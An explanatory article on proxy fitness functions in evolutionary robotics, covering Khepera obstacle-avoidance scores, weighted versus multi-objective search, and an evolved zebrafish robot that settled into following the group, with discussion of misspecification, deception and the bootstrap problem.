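# Proxy fitness functions in evolutionary robotics: when evolved robots settle on an easy behaviour instead of the intended one

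## What is a fitness function in evolutionary robotics, and why is it a proxy?

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed the programs that steer robots instead of writing them by hand. A computer produces a batch of programs at random, tries each one on a real or simulated robot, scores what the robot does, and makes the next batch from altered copies of the best scorers. The rule that assigns the score is the fitness function. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that mutation and selection might produce intelligent machines too difficult for a person to design. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, date the first experiments on autonomous robots to the early 1990s. Researchers have since evolved wheeled robots that return to a charging point and legged robots that walk. Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2018), in *Evolutionary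 optimisation of neural network models for fish collective behaviours*, used the method to imitate the movements of zebrafish.

The fitness function is the designer's main way of guiding the evolutionary search. It is usually a proxy because it measures the intended behaviour indirectly, through something that a sensor or simulator can record and that the designer hopes correlates with the behaviour.

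Researchers call the evolving program a controller. It turns sensor readings into motor commands and is usually an artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. Networks suit the purpose because they can work from raw sensor readings and drive the motors directly, as the review *Evolutionary robotics* points out, and because a small change to the weights usually makes a small change to the behaviour. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* reports that the approach is still in use, for instance in the design of robot swarms.

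### One generation

One of the field's standard experiments used Khepera, a two-wheeled, disc-shaped robot 55 millimetres across. It had eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, which responded to objects closer than four or five centimetres. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada put the robot in a looping corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide, where its task was to drive around without hitting the walls. Each sensor fed one input of a small neural network, whose two outputs set the speeds of the two wheels.

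A run started with 80 neural-network controllers whose weights were random, so at first the robot moved at random and often crashed. The computer loaded one controller, let the robot move for a fixed number of steps of a few hundred milliseconds each, and averaged its score over those steps. It then drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that the next controller would not start where the last one had ended up. After testing all 80, the computer copied them in proportion to their scores, paired the copies at random, swapped stretches of weights within some pairs (crossover) and added small random amounts to some weights (mutation). It then tested this new population in the same way. Each generation took about 40 minutes, and by around the fiftieth, the best controllers were driving the robot in smooth, complete laps.

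At each step the score was

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The three factors reward speed, straight driving and distance from obstacles. A robot that spins on the spot has a high V, but its wheels turn in opposite directions, so the middle factor drops towards zero and takes the whole product with it.

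In a second experiment, on recharging, Floreano and Mondada removed that middle factor and noted that a robot could now do reasonably well by spinning somewhere far from the walls. The evolved robots still roamed the arena. Their simulated battery ran out after 50 steps unless they crossed a charging patch, and an empty battery ended the trial, so a robot that spun in one place had less time to collect points.

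### The landscape that the search climbs

A fitness landscape is a map in which each point is one possible setting of the network's weights and the height is the score for that setting. The map needs one dimension for each weight, so it cannot be drawn even for Khepera's network, which has sixteen connections between sensors and wheels. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, plotted the score against the two wheel speeds and cautioned that the plot left out the weights and the physical surroundings.

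A robot's fitness depends on its body and surroundings as well as the formula. The formula for Φ gives the same value whether Khepera drives forwards or backwards, but in the corridor, robots that led with their two-sensor end got stuck in corners they could not detect and soon disappeared from the population. The best robots also settled well below full speed. Floreano and Keller report that when speeds were artificially raised, robots collided with walls because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, too slowly to detect a wall in time.

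Mutation moves controllers in small steps across this map, and selection keeps the steps that lead upwards. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in their survey *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, class most of the field's algorithms as hill-climbing with a random element. A hill-climber can end at a local optimum, a controller that scores better than all similar controllers but worse than some very different one. A controller that always turns left at a wall might be a local optimum if every slight change makes the robot clumsier and only a thorough rewiring would let it turn both ways. Researchers call a landscape deceptive when its slope leads away from the best solutions. Nelson and colleagues describe the landscapes in robotics as extremely rugged, and add that the only way to tell a well-trained network from a poor one is to run it.

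### One number or several

Floreano and Mondada multiplied speed, straightness and clearance into one number, so a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero. The common alternative is a weighted sum, in which the designer chooses a weight for each term and a high value on one term can make up for a low value on another.

Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared these choices on a simulated version of the corridor task. They split the score into two quantities: motion, which is high when the robot drives fast and straight, and clearance, which is high when it stays away from the walls. Their weighted sum was

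γ × motion + (1 − γ) × clearance

with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that one robot parks in an open spot and gets 0 for motion and 1 for clearance, while another drives competently and gets 0.7 for both. With γ at 0.5 the driver wins, by 0.7 to 0.5. With γ at 0.2 the parked robot wins, by 0.8 to 0.7.

The experiment gave similar results. With γ at 0.2, the search stayed trapped among robots that avoided obstacles and did little else. At 0.6 and 0.8, it mostly found robots that drove fast and straight without avoiding the walls. Only 0.4 and 0.5 reliably produced robots that did both, so changing this one weight by 0.1 was enough to lose the behaviour. Before seeing the results, a designer has little basis for choosing that weight.

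All of this is single-objective search, which maximises one number. Multi-objective search scores each quantity separately. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controllers that no other dominates form the Pareto front, and any controller that beats one of them on one objective does worse on another. In the example above, the parked robot and the competent driver are both on the front. A robot with 0.6 for motion and 0.6 for clearance is not, because the driver beats it on both. The designer chooses a controller from the front at the end of the run.

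In the maze, the robots that Trianni and López-Ibáñez evolved with a product score all drove fast and, at a wall, spun quickly away, always in the same direction. A robot that does this doesn't have to work out which way the corridor turns, and it comes close to the best possible product score. However, it also gets stuck in one part of the circuit, and none of these robots visited as much as 20% of the maze. The multi-objective runs produced the same behaviour, along with useless robots that only drove fast or only kept clear of walls. But they also produced wall-followers, which give up some speed to hold a constant distance from the nearest wall, and which explored the maze far better. The multi-objective runs had no advantage on the product score, but they preserved wall-followers, which that score would have ranked lower. Trying many values of γ produced wall-followers only occasionally,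 and in theory a weighted sum cannot reach every point on a front that bends inwards, whatever the weights.

CMA-ES is an example of a single-objective search method for continuous parameters such as network weights. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, moves the distribution's centre to a weighted average of the best candidates, and adjusts the distribution's shape and size before drawing again. Hansen (2016) explains the algorithm in detail in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*.

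Deb and Jain (2014), in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm*, designed NSGA-III for problems with four or more objectives. *GPU-accelerated Evolutionary Many-objective Optimization Using Tensorized NSGA-III* (2025) explains that the algorithm pools parents and offspring, sorts them into layers with the undominated ones first, and fills the next generation layer by layer. When a layer is too big to fit, the algorithm uses evenly spread reference points to choose which of the layer's members to keep, so that the survivors cover a range of trade-offs.

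### What the designer wants and what the robot can measure

In their 1994 report, Floreano and Mondada wanted a robot that would maximise "some sort of exploration measure" while avoiding obstacles. Their fitness formula did not include exploration, because they wanted a score the robot could compute from its own sensors and wheels, and Khepera's sensors could not measure its position. Such a score might one day let the robot keep adapting in any environment without outside help. The formula instead rewarded speed and straight movement as proxies for exploration, and low proximity-sensor readings as a proxy for avoiding obstacles.

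A proxy that works in one setting can fail in another that looks nearly identical. The proxy worked on the physical robot, since a Khepera that drives fast, straight and clear of the walls does go round the loop. Trianni and López-Ibáñez copied the main features of that corridor and used much the same formula with a different robot, but got the robots that spin at walls and visit less than a fifth of the maze.

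Trianni and López-Ibáñez point out that the real objective is the behaviour, and the fitness function is only a means of obtaining it. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, observe that nobody can infer a fitness function from a description of the desired result, and that most designers proceed by trial and error. They imagine a legged robot whose score adds up the activity of its motors and a reward for keeping its belly off the floor, both of which are easy to measure with on-board sensors. A robot that walks well scores high on both, but so does one that dances on the spot, and Floreano and Urzelai warn that the designer may get dancing instead of walking.

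### How much of the answer the score contains

Nelson and colleagues sorted the fitness functions in their survey by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand. They first distinguish two kinds of term within a fitness function. Behavioural terms measure how the robot acts, such as its wheel speeds or its response to a sensor. Aggregate terms measure what the robot has achieved, regardless of how.

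Their example is again a robot that should avoid obstacles. The designer might reward it for turning whenever its front sensors fire at close range. This will probably produce a robot that avoids obstacles, but selection acts on the turning, which the designer has assumed will prevent collisions. The designer would need to assume less if the fitness function counted collisions instead.

The survey's seven classes run from scores that contain nearly the whole answer to scores that contain almost none of it.

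| Class | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing recorded responses, for example those of a human operator | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in the way the designer expects a solution to act | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill at first, then harder ones as the designer changes the score | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture, such as reaching a light and also facing it on the way | Moderate |
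| Environmental incremental | The same result throughout, in surroundings that become harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing well against other evolving robots, such as catching or escaping them | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task, such as the number of objects brought to a nest | Very low |

Khepera's corridor score is behavioural because its three factors measure how the robot moves and what it senses, not whether it travelled anywhere. Behavioural and tailored functions made up by far the largest group in the survey.

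Even an aggregate score can need adjusting. One team in the survey evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots together and scored them on distance travelled. The team let each robot settle before measuring, because otherwise a robot could gain distance just by falling over.

### The designer's dilemma

The drawback of a detailed fitness function is that it settles the solution in advance. Nelson and colleagues describe an eight-legged robot whose fitness function prescribed one movement for each of four situations: path clear, obstacle on the left, obstacle on the right, and bumper pressed. The robot evolved to make those movements, and Nelson and colleagues judged that the researcher had indirectly programmed a known solution. According to Floreano and Urzelai, extra terms are also difficult to weight, increase the chance of local optima, and may make the task too hard for a random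 first generation.

A score that measures only success avoids dictating the method, but it may lead to the bootstrap problem: if every controller in the first generation scores zero, selection has no differences to act on and evolution does not begin. For example, a robot might have to find scattered objects and carry them to a nest, with a score that counts the objects in the nest. A random network will almost never deliver one, so the whole first generation may score zero.

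This dilemma is worse for some tasks than others. Floreano and Urzelai gave a Khepera robot points only for time spent under a lit lamp, and the robot had to switch the lamp on by crossing a black patch at the far end of the arena. A robot that failed to complete the sequence scored zero, yet working controllers evolved. Nelson and colleagues surveyed the field and found that aggregate scores, or scores with little built-in knowledge, had succeeded on all of its common tasks. Those tasks are simple, though. The most complex behaviours in the survey combined three or four skills, and Nelson and colleagues expected harder tasks to need new ways of scoring.

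Some designers combine the two approaches. In one team game, robots searched a maze for their opponents' home marker, and controllers gained or lost points for wins, draws and losses. While no controller in the population could win a game, the researchers instead scored distance travelled, with penalties for getting stuck.

The survey gives no failure rate for any of these methods. Nearly all the papers it covers report robots that did the intended task, and Nelson and colleagues caution that most attempts that produced no working controller were probably never published. Its many examples of successful fitness functions are therefore weak evidence about how often a designer's first choice of proxy goes wrong.

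## What happened when a robot was evolved to pass as a zebrafish?

Biologists who study how animals move in groups would like to control one member of the group. They can't tell a live fish when to turn, but a robot that the fish treat as a companion can repeat the same move while a camera records how the others respond. Cazenille, Collignon and colleagues (2018), in *How mimetic should a robotic fish be to socially integrate*, built such a system for zebrafish, a small species common in laboratories. A wheeled robot under the tank uses magnets to pull a lure through the water, and the lure is shaped and coloured like a zebrafish.

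A robotic lure has to swim like a zebrafish as well as look like one. In several earlier projects, the robot steered towards the centroid of the group, the average position of its members. Cazenille and colleagues objected that fish do not do this, and that a robot which does can only follow. Any zebrafish in a group may set off first and draw the others after it, so a robot for studying collective decisions must also be able to lead. *How to Blend a Robot within a Group of Zebrafish* (Cazenille, Chemtob and colleagues, May 2018) made the same distinction between a "passive follower" and a real member of the group. The team had therefore already described passive following as unwanted when, in August 2018, it reported an evolved robot that had settled on something close to it.

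Until then the team had written its fish models by hand and used evolution only to tune their parameters. These models take a long time to build because someone must first work out which features of fish behaviour matter. In the August study, Cazenille and colleagues replaced the hand-written model with a neural network and evolved its weights using a score for resemblance to real fish.

### Four recorded fish and a simulated fifth

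The score needed real fish as a reference. Ten groups of five adult zebrafish, fifty different fish, each swam for 30 minutes in a square white tank one metre across while a camera recorded them at 15 frames a second. Tracking software extracted their positions from the video. The fish mostly kept near the walls and near one another, and seldom crossed the centre. The groups differed noticeably in how tightly they held together and how closely they followed the walls.

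No robot entered the water in this study. For each test, the computer replayed the recorded paths of four fish and added a simulated robot as the fifth member of the group. At each of the 27,000 time steps in a half-hour simulation, the robot's network received 18 numbers:

- the distance and direction of each of the four fish, and the difference between each fish's heading and the robot's own
- the distance and direction of the nearest wall
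- the robot's own speed and turning rate, now and one step earlier

The network returned two numbers, a change in speed and a change in turning rate. A single layer of 100 units connected the inputs to the outputs, so evolution had to set about 2,000 weights, far more than in Khepera's corridor network. Cazenille and colleagues also tried an echo state network, in which 100 units feed back into one another and so retain some information about earlier inputs.

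### How the biomimetism score works

The intended behaviour was to move like a zebrafish in company. The fitness function, which the team calls the biomimetism score, replaces this with five quantities that a computer can extract from the tracks:

- the distances between individuals
- linear speed, or how fast an individual moves
- angular speed, or how fast its heading turns
- polarisation, or how well the group is aligned
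- the distance from each individual to the nearest wall

To calculate polarisation, we represent each of the five animals as an arrow of length 1 that points where it is heading, add the arrows, and divide the length of the result by five. If all five head north, polarisation is 1. If four head north and one heads south, the arrows partly cancel and polarisation is 0.6.

No single value of these quantities is correct, since a real fish is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. The score therefore compares whole distributions. For each quantity the computer divides the possible values into bins and works out what share of the observations falls into each bin. This gives one histogram for the group that contains the robot and another for the groups of real fish. The difference between two histograms X and Y is their Hellinger distance:

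H(X, Y) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√Xᵢ − √Yᵢ)² )

Here Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the shares in bin i, and the sum runs over all the bins. H is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 when they have no occupied bins in common. Cazenille and colleagues had chosen this measure for their live-fish work because, unlike many alternatives, it is bounded and gives the same value whichever histogram comes first.

Suppose speed has only two bins, slow and fast. The real fish are slow 64% of the time and fast 36% of the time, and the group with the robot is slow 36% of the time and fast 64%. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6 for the fish, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the group with the robot. They differ by 0.2 in each bin, so the squared differences add up to 0.08. The square root of 0.08, divided by √2, gives H = 0.2. The score uses similarity, which is 1 − H, so the group with the robot gets 0.8 out of 1 for speed even though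 its proportions of slow and fast are the reverse of the fish's.

The last step multiplies the five similarities and takes the fifth root:

S = ⁵√( I(distances) × I(linear speed) × I(angular speed) × I(polarisation) × I(wall) )

where I is the similarity for each feature. The formula as printed in the August paper has mismatched subscripts, and would compare, for example, the linear speeds of one group with the wall distances of the other. The stray letters match those in the May paper, where Cazenille and colleagues scored a different set of features in a two-room tank, so they are probably left over from that formula. Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2018), in *Modelling zebrafish collective behaviours with multilayer perceptrons optimised by evolutionary algorithms*, a follow-up from November, compare each feature with itself, as the version above does.

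### What the score can and cannot tell apart

The total score is the fifth root of the product of the five feature scores, which is their geometric mean. If any feature scores zero, the total is zero, as in Floreano and Mondada's corridor formula, but otherwise a high score on one feature can make up for low scores on others. For example, a hypothetical robot that scores 0.9 for matching the spacing of real fish and 0.75 on each of the other four features gets a total of 0.78. A second robot that scores 0.7 for spacing and 0.8 on each of the others also gets 0.78, so the total can't distinguish a robot that specialises in spacing from one that is slightly better at everything else.

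The scores are also inflated, because the histograms describe the whole group and four of its five members are recordings of real fish. If a robot's speed never fell in the range of the fish but the other four members matched the reference perfectly, 80% of the speed histogram would still be correct, and the similarity would be about 0.68 rather than 0. Cazenille and colleagues note in the November paper that replayed fish in a group move its speed score closer to that of real fish. A related group-level index showed a similar effect in the tank with live fish, where a lure on a random walk scored 0.81 and one with a fish-like model scored 0.86.

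A similarity of 1 is not a realistic target either, because real fish differ from one another. Papaspyros, Theraulaz and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the biomimicry gap in biohybrid robot-fish pairs*, measured this in another species, the rummy-nose tetra. They split their fish-only recordings at random into two sets and found an average distance of 0.10 between the sets over six features. They leave out the final square root when they compute the Hellinger distance, so their 0.10 would be roughly 0.32 on the scale used for the zebrafish, or a similarity of 0.68. The figure does not carry over directly to groups of five zebrafish, but it explains why Cazenille and colleagues judged their robots against the spread of scores among the fish-only groups.

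The August paper also describes the score as a measure of the robot's social acceptance by the fish, which goes even further beyond what the team observed. In the live-fish study, lures that looked and moved more like fish integrated better, but the team measured integration there too by comparing group statistics, and assumed that similar statistics meant acceptance. The August simulations could not test acceptance at all, because recorded fish cannot respond to a robot.

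### Two kinds of search

One set of runs used CMA-ES to optimise only the biomimetism score. The other runs used NSGA-III to optimise that score alongside two diversity objectives. The first, genotypic diversity, was the average distance between a controller's weights and those of the other controllers in the population. Cazenille and colleagues computed the second, behavioural diversity, from the differences between controllers' five similarity marks. A controller that behaved unusually could therefore survive for a while despite a mediocre score.

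The team evolved the simple feedforward network with both CMA-ES and NSGA-III, and the echo state network with NSGA-III only. Each run had a population of 60 controllers and lasted 300 generations, for a total of 18,000 tested controllers. The team repeated each kind of run ten times.

### The robot that followed

The best CMA-ES robot stayed close to the group but swam faster than the fish. When it got too far ahead, it quickly turned back towards the group's centroid, leaving small circles along its path. Cazenille and colleagues write that this kind of run "sacrifices biomimetism to focus mainly on group-following behaviour". The distances between individuals were closer to those of real fish with this robot than with either of the NSGA-III robots.

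The NSGA-III robots rarely moved in loops. Their scores often fell within the range of the fish-only groups, except for spacing between individuals. They sometimes trailed behind the group, possibly because small errors in their path opened a gap. The echo state network usually scored slightly lower than the feedforward network, and its spacing scores varied widely. All the robots tended to follow the walls, as the fish did.

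The team's explanation is that CMA-ES, which had no reward for behavioural diversity, concentrated on "the one that is easier to find (namely the group-following behaviour)" and got stuck in that local optimum. This is plausible because the network receives the distance and direction of every fish as inputs, so turning towards them takes little computation. A robot that stays with the fish also picks up some of their other habits without needing a separate behaviour for each. In the live-fish study, Cazenille and colleagues had given their robot no attraction to walls, but it followed the walls because the fish did.

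If the explanation is right, the follower resulted more from a failure of the search than from a flaw in the score. The team reports that the best NSGA-III controllers reached higher totals on the same biomimetism score, so better solutions existed that CMA-ES did not find. Floreano and Urzelai's dancing robot is different because even a perfect search might have produced it.

However, Cazenille and colleagues did not directly test whether the follower is a local optimum. One could change its weights slightly in many directions and check that the score always drops, or restart the search from the follower with larger steps and see whether it escapes. They report neither test, and they do not show how the score rose over the generations. CMA-ES may still have been improving when its 300 generations ran out.

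That possibility is plausible because CMA-ES in its standard form estimates how every weight varies with every other. For 2,000 weights, that meant estimating about two million numbers from 18,000 tests. The May paper used the same population size and number of generations with NSGA-II, the predecessor of NSGA-III, but to tune a hand-built model with far fewer parameters. In the November follow-up, which allowed 60,000 tests per run, CMA-ES produced the highest-scoring controllers in groups with three or five simulated fish.

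### Algorithm or diversity?

Cazenille and colleagues credit the better result to diversity, but the NSGA-III runs differed from the CMA-ES runs in both their objectives and their search algorithm. CMA-ES searches around one centre at a time, while NSGA-III can keep controllers from several regions at once. An algorithm like NSGA-III might have avoided the follower even without diversity objectives.

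The study did not include a run of the same evolutionary algorithm on the biomimetism score alone, or of CMA-ES with a diversity bonus added to its score. Either would have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the objectives. Without one, the main comparison is evidence only that this combination of algorithm and objectives beat the other on this task, with this number of tests.

The team also analysed only the best evolved controllers. The spread in its plots comes from ten trials, which for the robots means ten simulations, so the plots don't show how much the evolutionary runs differed. If the highest-scoring controller from ten CMA-ES runs was a follower, then none of the ten runs found anything that scored better. But the other nine may have produced quite different controllers, and the gap between CMA-ES and NSGA-III may be no larger than the gap between a lucky and an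 unlucky run of either. The paper gives the scores only as plots, with no significance tests, so readers have to judge the differences by eye. The same ten groups of fish were used both as the target of the search and to evaluate the results, so it is unclear how the controllers would do beside fish they had not evolved with.

### Fish that cannot react

The replayed fish matter more for the interpretation than any of this. The four recorded fish repeat the same paths whatever the robot does, so they don't follow it when it crosses the tank or swerve when it blocks their way. Their paths do include responses to a fifth fish, which was in the tank during the recording and which the robot has replaced.

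In such a simulation, the robot can keep a fish-like distance from the others only by adjusting to them. It cannot lead them, and a robot that tries to lead scores like one that has strayed. The set-up therefore favours following whichever algorithm is used, and the NSGA-III robots were also followers in this limited sense. The CMA-ES robot differed in how closely it followed and how much other behaviour it gave up.

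Cazenille and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They evolved a single robot because evolving a whole group would have been much harder, with individuals leaving and rejoining it and each one affecting the rest. Unresponsive companions may make a difference, though. In the November experiments, groups of three simulated fish and two replayed ones matched the spacing of real fish less well than groups of five simulated fish. They suggest that it is easier to stay together with companions that respond.

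The August study therefore could not have fully produced the behaviour the team wanted. Even with a perfect search and perfect histograms, the simulation could not reward a zebrafish for being able to both initiate a departure and join one.

### The loops that would not go away

The looping began before the team compared algorithms. Cazenille and colleagues' earlier scores did not include polarisation, and their networks evolved an unnatural habit of looping to catch up with the group. They added polarisation to correct this, the usual trial and error of fitness design, but the loops remained, most of all in the CMA-ES runs.

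A rough calculation suggests why the new term had so little effect. When the robot makes a full circle beside four fish that all swim the same way, polarisation dips from 1 to 0.6 and recovers. Zebrafish do not form stable, aligned schools, so low polarisation is common in real groups too, and a brief dip does not stand out. Suppose polarisation is sorted into two bins, low and high, and real groups spend half their time in each. If the loops shift 5% of the time from high to low, the similarity for polarisation falls from 1 to about 0.96, and taking the fifth root reduces the drop in the total score to less than 1%. The robot still scores higher overall if rushing back to the group improves its spacing enough to outweigh that loss.

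Including angular speed in the August score did not prevent the loops, though it seems the more natural safeguard because a looping robot turns far more than a fish on a straight course. Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2019), in *Automatic Calibration of Artificial Neural Networks for Zebrafish Collective Behaviours*, later dropped angular speed from the fitness function. Its distribution was always much the same for evolved controllers as for random ones, so it could do little to guide selection.

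In the November paper, the loops appeared under every method. In the plotted examples they were especially common with NSGA-III, the reverse of the August pattern. Cazenille and colleagues concluded that the loops are hard to prevent, and called their fitness function "ill-defined" because it captures only part of what fish do and merges several unrelated measures. Small loops appeared again in 2019, under both CMA-ES and a different search method. By then Cazenille and colleagues had also concluded that the total score can improve while individual features stay unrealistic. For instance, a robot may keep the right distance from its neighbours but follow the walls erratically.

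More diversity in the search cannot cure this fault if the fault barely affects the score. All five histograms discard the order of events, so they record how often the robot turned at a given rate but not whether it kept turning for one step or a whole circle. Papaspyros and colleagues supplement their histograms with three measures of how an animal's motion at one moment relates to its motion later, which they describe as particularly difficult for a model to reproduce. One is the average squared distance of a fish from its starting point after a given time. This measure would distinguish a robot that keeps circling from a fish that swims at the same speed along a wall, because the robot ends up closer to where it started.

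## Why does the search stop at the easy behaviour?

According to Doncieux (2014), in *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, a fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. The controller with the highest score counts as the solution, and the scores of all the others determine which way the population moves. A function can serve well in one role and badly in the other. When a robot dances on the spot or trails after its companions, the designer can't tell from its behaviour alone in which role the function failed.

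If the wrong behaviour gets the highest score, the goal is at fault. This is usually called misspecification. For example, Floreano and Urzelai's legged robot can score as well by dancing as by walking.

The search can fail to reach the intended behaviour even when that behaviour has the highest score. If reaching it requires passing through controllers that score worse than the current ones, selection discards them and the search stays at a local optimum, a problem called deception. In the bootstrap problem, every controller in the first generation scores equally badly, so the scores give selection no guidance at all. *Open issues in evolutionary robotics* (Silva, Duarte and colleagues, 2016) lists both problems alongside the reality gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on a physical robot.

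### Scoring a controller that already works

To distinguish a misspecified fitness function from a failed search, the designer can take a controller that already shows the intended behaviour and score it under the same conditions as the evolved one. If the known good controller scores higher, the search missed a better solution; otherwise, the fitness function is misspecified. The designer can detect the bootstrap problem from the first generation's scores alone.

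A reference can be available before evolution has produced a good controller, because it can be slow, crude or useful only once. A person could steer the robot by remote control, or a programmer could write a routine for a single arena. Sometimes another search supplies the reference, as with Trianni and López-Ibáñez's wall-followers. These explored better than the spinning robots but had a lower product score, which means the fitness function was misspecified.

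In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) describe a case from picture evolution with the opposite result. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations by repeatedly choosing the images they found appealing. Woolley and Stanley then made the skull the goal, scoring images higher the more they resembled it. The same evolutionary algorithm failed to recreate the skull in 20 runs of 30,000 generations each. The algorithm was known to be able to produce the skull, and the skull would have outscored everything in those runs, so the failure must have come from how the scores guided the search.

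A reference controller that outscores the evolved one shows that the search failed, but only if it uses the same sensors and the same size of network, so that the search could have produced it. Otherwise, the evolved network may just have been too small for the job.

The comparison also covers only how the score ranks one pair of controllers, so a third controller might score higher than both and still do the wrong thing. Nor does it show whether the search is stuck or has run out of time. To find out, the designer has to let the run continue or restart it from different random weights.

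### Was the follower the best score or a failed search?

For the zebrafish robot, the feedforward controllers from the NSGA-III runs are a fairer reference than a real zebrafish. A higher score for a real fish would not prove that a network with 18 inputs and 100 hidden units could have done better, whereas these controllers had the same network, the same inputs and the same replayed companions as the CMA-ES follower. Cazenille and colleagues reported that they scored higher than the follower, so the CMA-ES search failed as measured by the score itself.

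The NSGA-III controllers scored higher than the follower, but nobody had established that they were good. The comparison therefore shows that the follower did not have the best available score, but not which behaviour does. If the best-scoring behaviour is also unlike a fish's, the score is both deceptive and misspecified, and a better search would overcome the deception but still arrive at the wrong behaviour.

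The bootstrap problem did not arise. Even a hopeless robot earned something, because the four real fish beside it filled most of the histograms.

### A step down before the way up

This invented example shows how a search can get stuck even when a better controller exists. The numbers below are scores for how closely three controllers match real fish, and the total is the geometric mean of each controller's scores, as in Cazenille and colleagues' work.

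| Controller | Spacing | Linear speed | Angular speed | Polarisation | Wall distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight follower | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.786 |
| Looser follower | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.768 |
| Fish-like controller | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.849 |

The tight follower rushes back to the group whenever it drifts away, which keeps its spacing realistic but makes it too fast. If a mutation weakens that reaction, the robot swims a little more calmly, but its spacing immediately becomes less realistic because it has no other way of staying with the group. The benefits of calmer swimming come only after further mutations have adjusted how it turns, lines up with the others and follows the walls.

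The change in a geometric mean depends on the proportional change in each score. The looser follower loses 16% on spacing and gains only 6% on speed, so its total drops. To break even, its speed similarity would have to rise from 0.70 to 0.83 in the same step. The dip also appears with ordinary averages, which would give the three controllers 0.790, 0.768 and 0.850, with the middle one still the worst.

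The selection rule determines what happens to the looser follower. If controllers are copied in proportion to their scores, as in Floreano and Mondada's corridor, the looser follower leaves about 98 copies for every 100 of the tight follower's. Its numbers relative to the tight follower's then halve roughly every 30 generations, which gives later mutations some time to build on it. A search that keeps only the better half of the population drops the looser follower as soon as tight followers fill that half. CMA-ES uses the candidates' ranking, not the size of the gaps between their scores, so a deficit of 0.018 lowers a controller by one place for each rival that scores within that gap.

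Strong selection can therefore hinder the search. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* describes an artificial problem in which a local optimum at fitness level 3 covers most of the space, and the search can reach the tiny best region only through levels 1 and 2. Stronger selection was a significant disadvantage on this problem. Methods that keep a range of fitness levels in the population, including low ones, did much better.

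However, one rejected step does not show that the search has reached a local optimum. The zebrafish network has about 2,000 weights, and the search needs only one combination of changes to them that raises the score. The example shows that the score drops along one route, but another route might avoid the drop. Some researchers consider plateaus more important, where most mutations leave the score unchanged and the population drifts. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) includes plateaus among the deficiencies of an objective, since a flat score doesn't indicate which way to go.

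### Where the idea of deception comes from

David Goldberg introduced deception in 1987, in work on genetic algorithms, which breed strings of digits. The theory at the time held that such algorithms find short stretches that do well and use crossover to join them into longer ones. Goldberg called a problem deceptive if the best short stretches, once joined, do not lead to the best complete string. *Modeling epigenetic evolutionary algorithms* (2021) reproduces a three-digit function that Goldberg proposed in 1989:

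| String | 111 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best string is 111, but in each position, strings with a 0 have a higher average value than strings with a 1. The averages are 19 and 11 for the first digit, 17 and 13 for the middle digit, and 16 and 14 for the last. The same is true of pairs of digits. Strings that begin with 00, for example, average 27, while strings that begin with 11 average 15. An algorithm that assembles the most successful pieces will arrive at 000. From there, changing any single digit lowers the value, and the strings one digit away from 111 have a value of 0.

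Whitley discussed deception in *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search* (1990), and Das and Whitley (1991) made the strongest version of the claim in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Others thought the field overrated deception. Search can also be difficult because of epistasis, the degree to which the effect of one gene depends on the others. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, report an argument that high epistasis is necessary for deception but not sufficient. The effect of one weight in a neural network nearly always depends on others, so robot controllers meet this condition without necessarily being deceptive.

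Roboticists now use the word "deceptive" more loosely. Gravina and colleagues describe a deceptive landscape as one where poor solutions surround the best one, and they don't mention crossover. Lehman and Stanley go further and call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is the woven finger trap, a tube that tightens when the person wearing it pulls. To escape, the person has to push their fingers together, which looks like moving away from the goal.

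Lehman and Stanley's definition is practical, but it makes deception depend on the algorithm and on how long someone is willing to run it. The fish score might count as deceptive for CMA-ES with 18,000 tests but not with 60,000. In their November paper, Cazenille and colleagues cautiously called the problem "potentially deceptive" because trade-offs between the different behaviours create many local optima. The narrower meaning, that a score is deceptive if its slope leads away from the best controllers, is more useful for diagnosis. It distinguishes a search that is merely slow and needs more computing time from one that is heading the wrong way, which more time would do little to help.

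### When a bigger jump would help

A mutation that changes several digits at once can skip the bad strings in between. In Goldberg's function, an algorithm at 000 reaches 111 if it flips all three digits together. But a real solution has other parts, and a large mutation damages them.

Suppose a string of 30 digits consists of ten such blocks, nine already at 111 and one stuck at 000. To fix the stuck block, a mutation must flip its three digits and leave the other 27 alone. If each digit flips with a probability of 1%, this happens about once in 1.3 million attempts. At 10% it happens about once in 17,000, which is the best rate possible with any single flip probability. At 50% the mutation is equivalent to guessing the entire string at random, and the odds are one in a billion.

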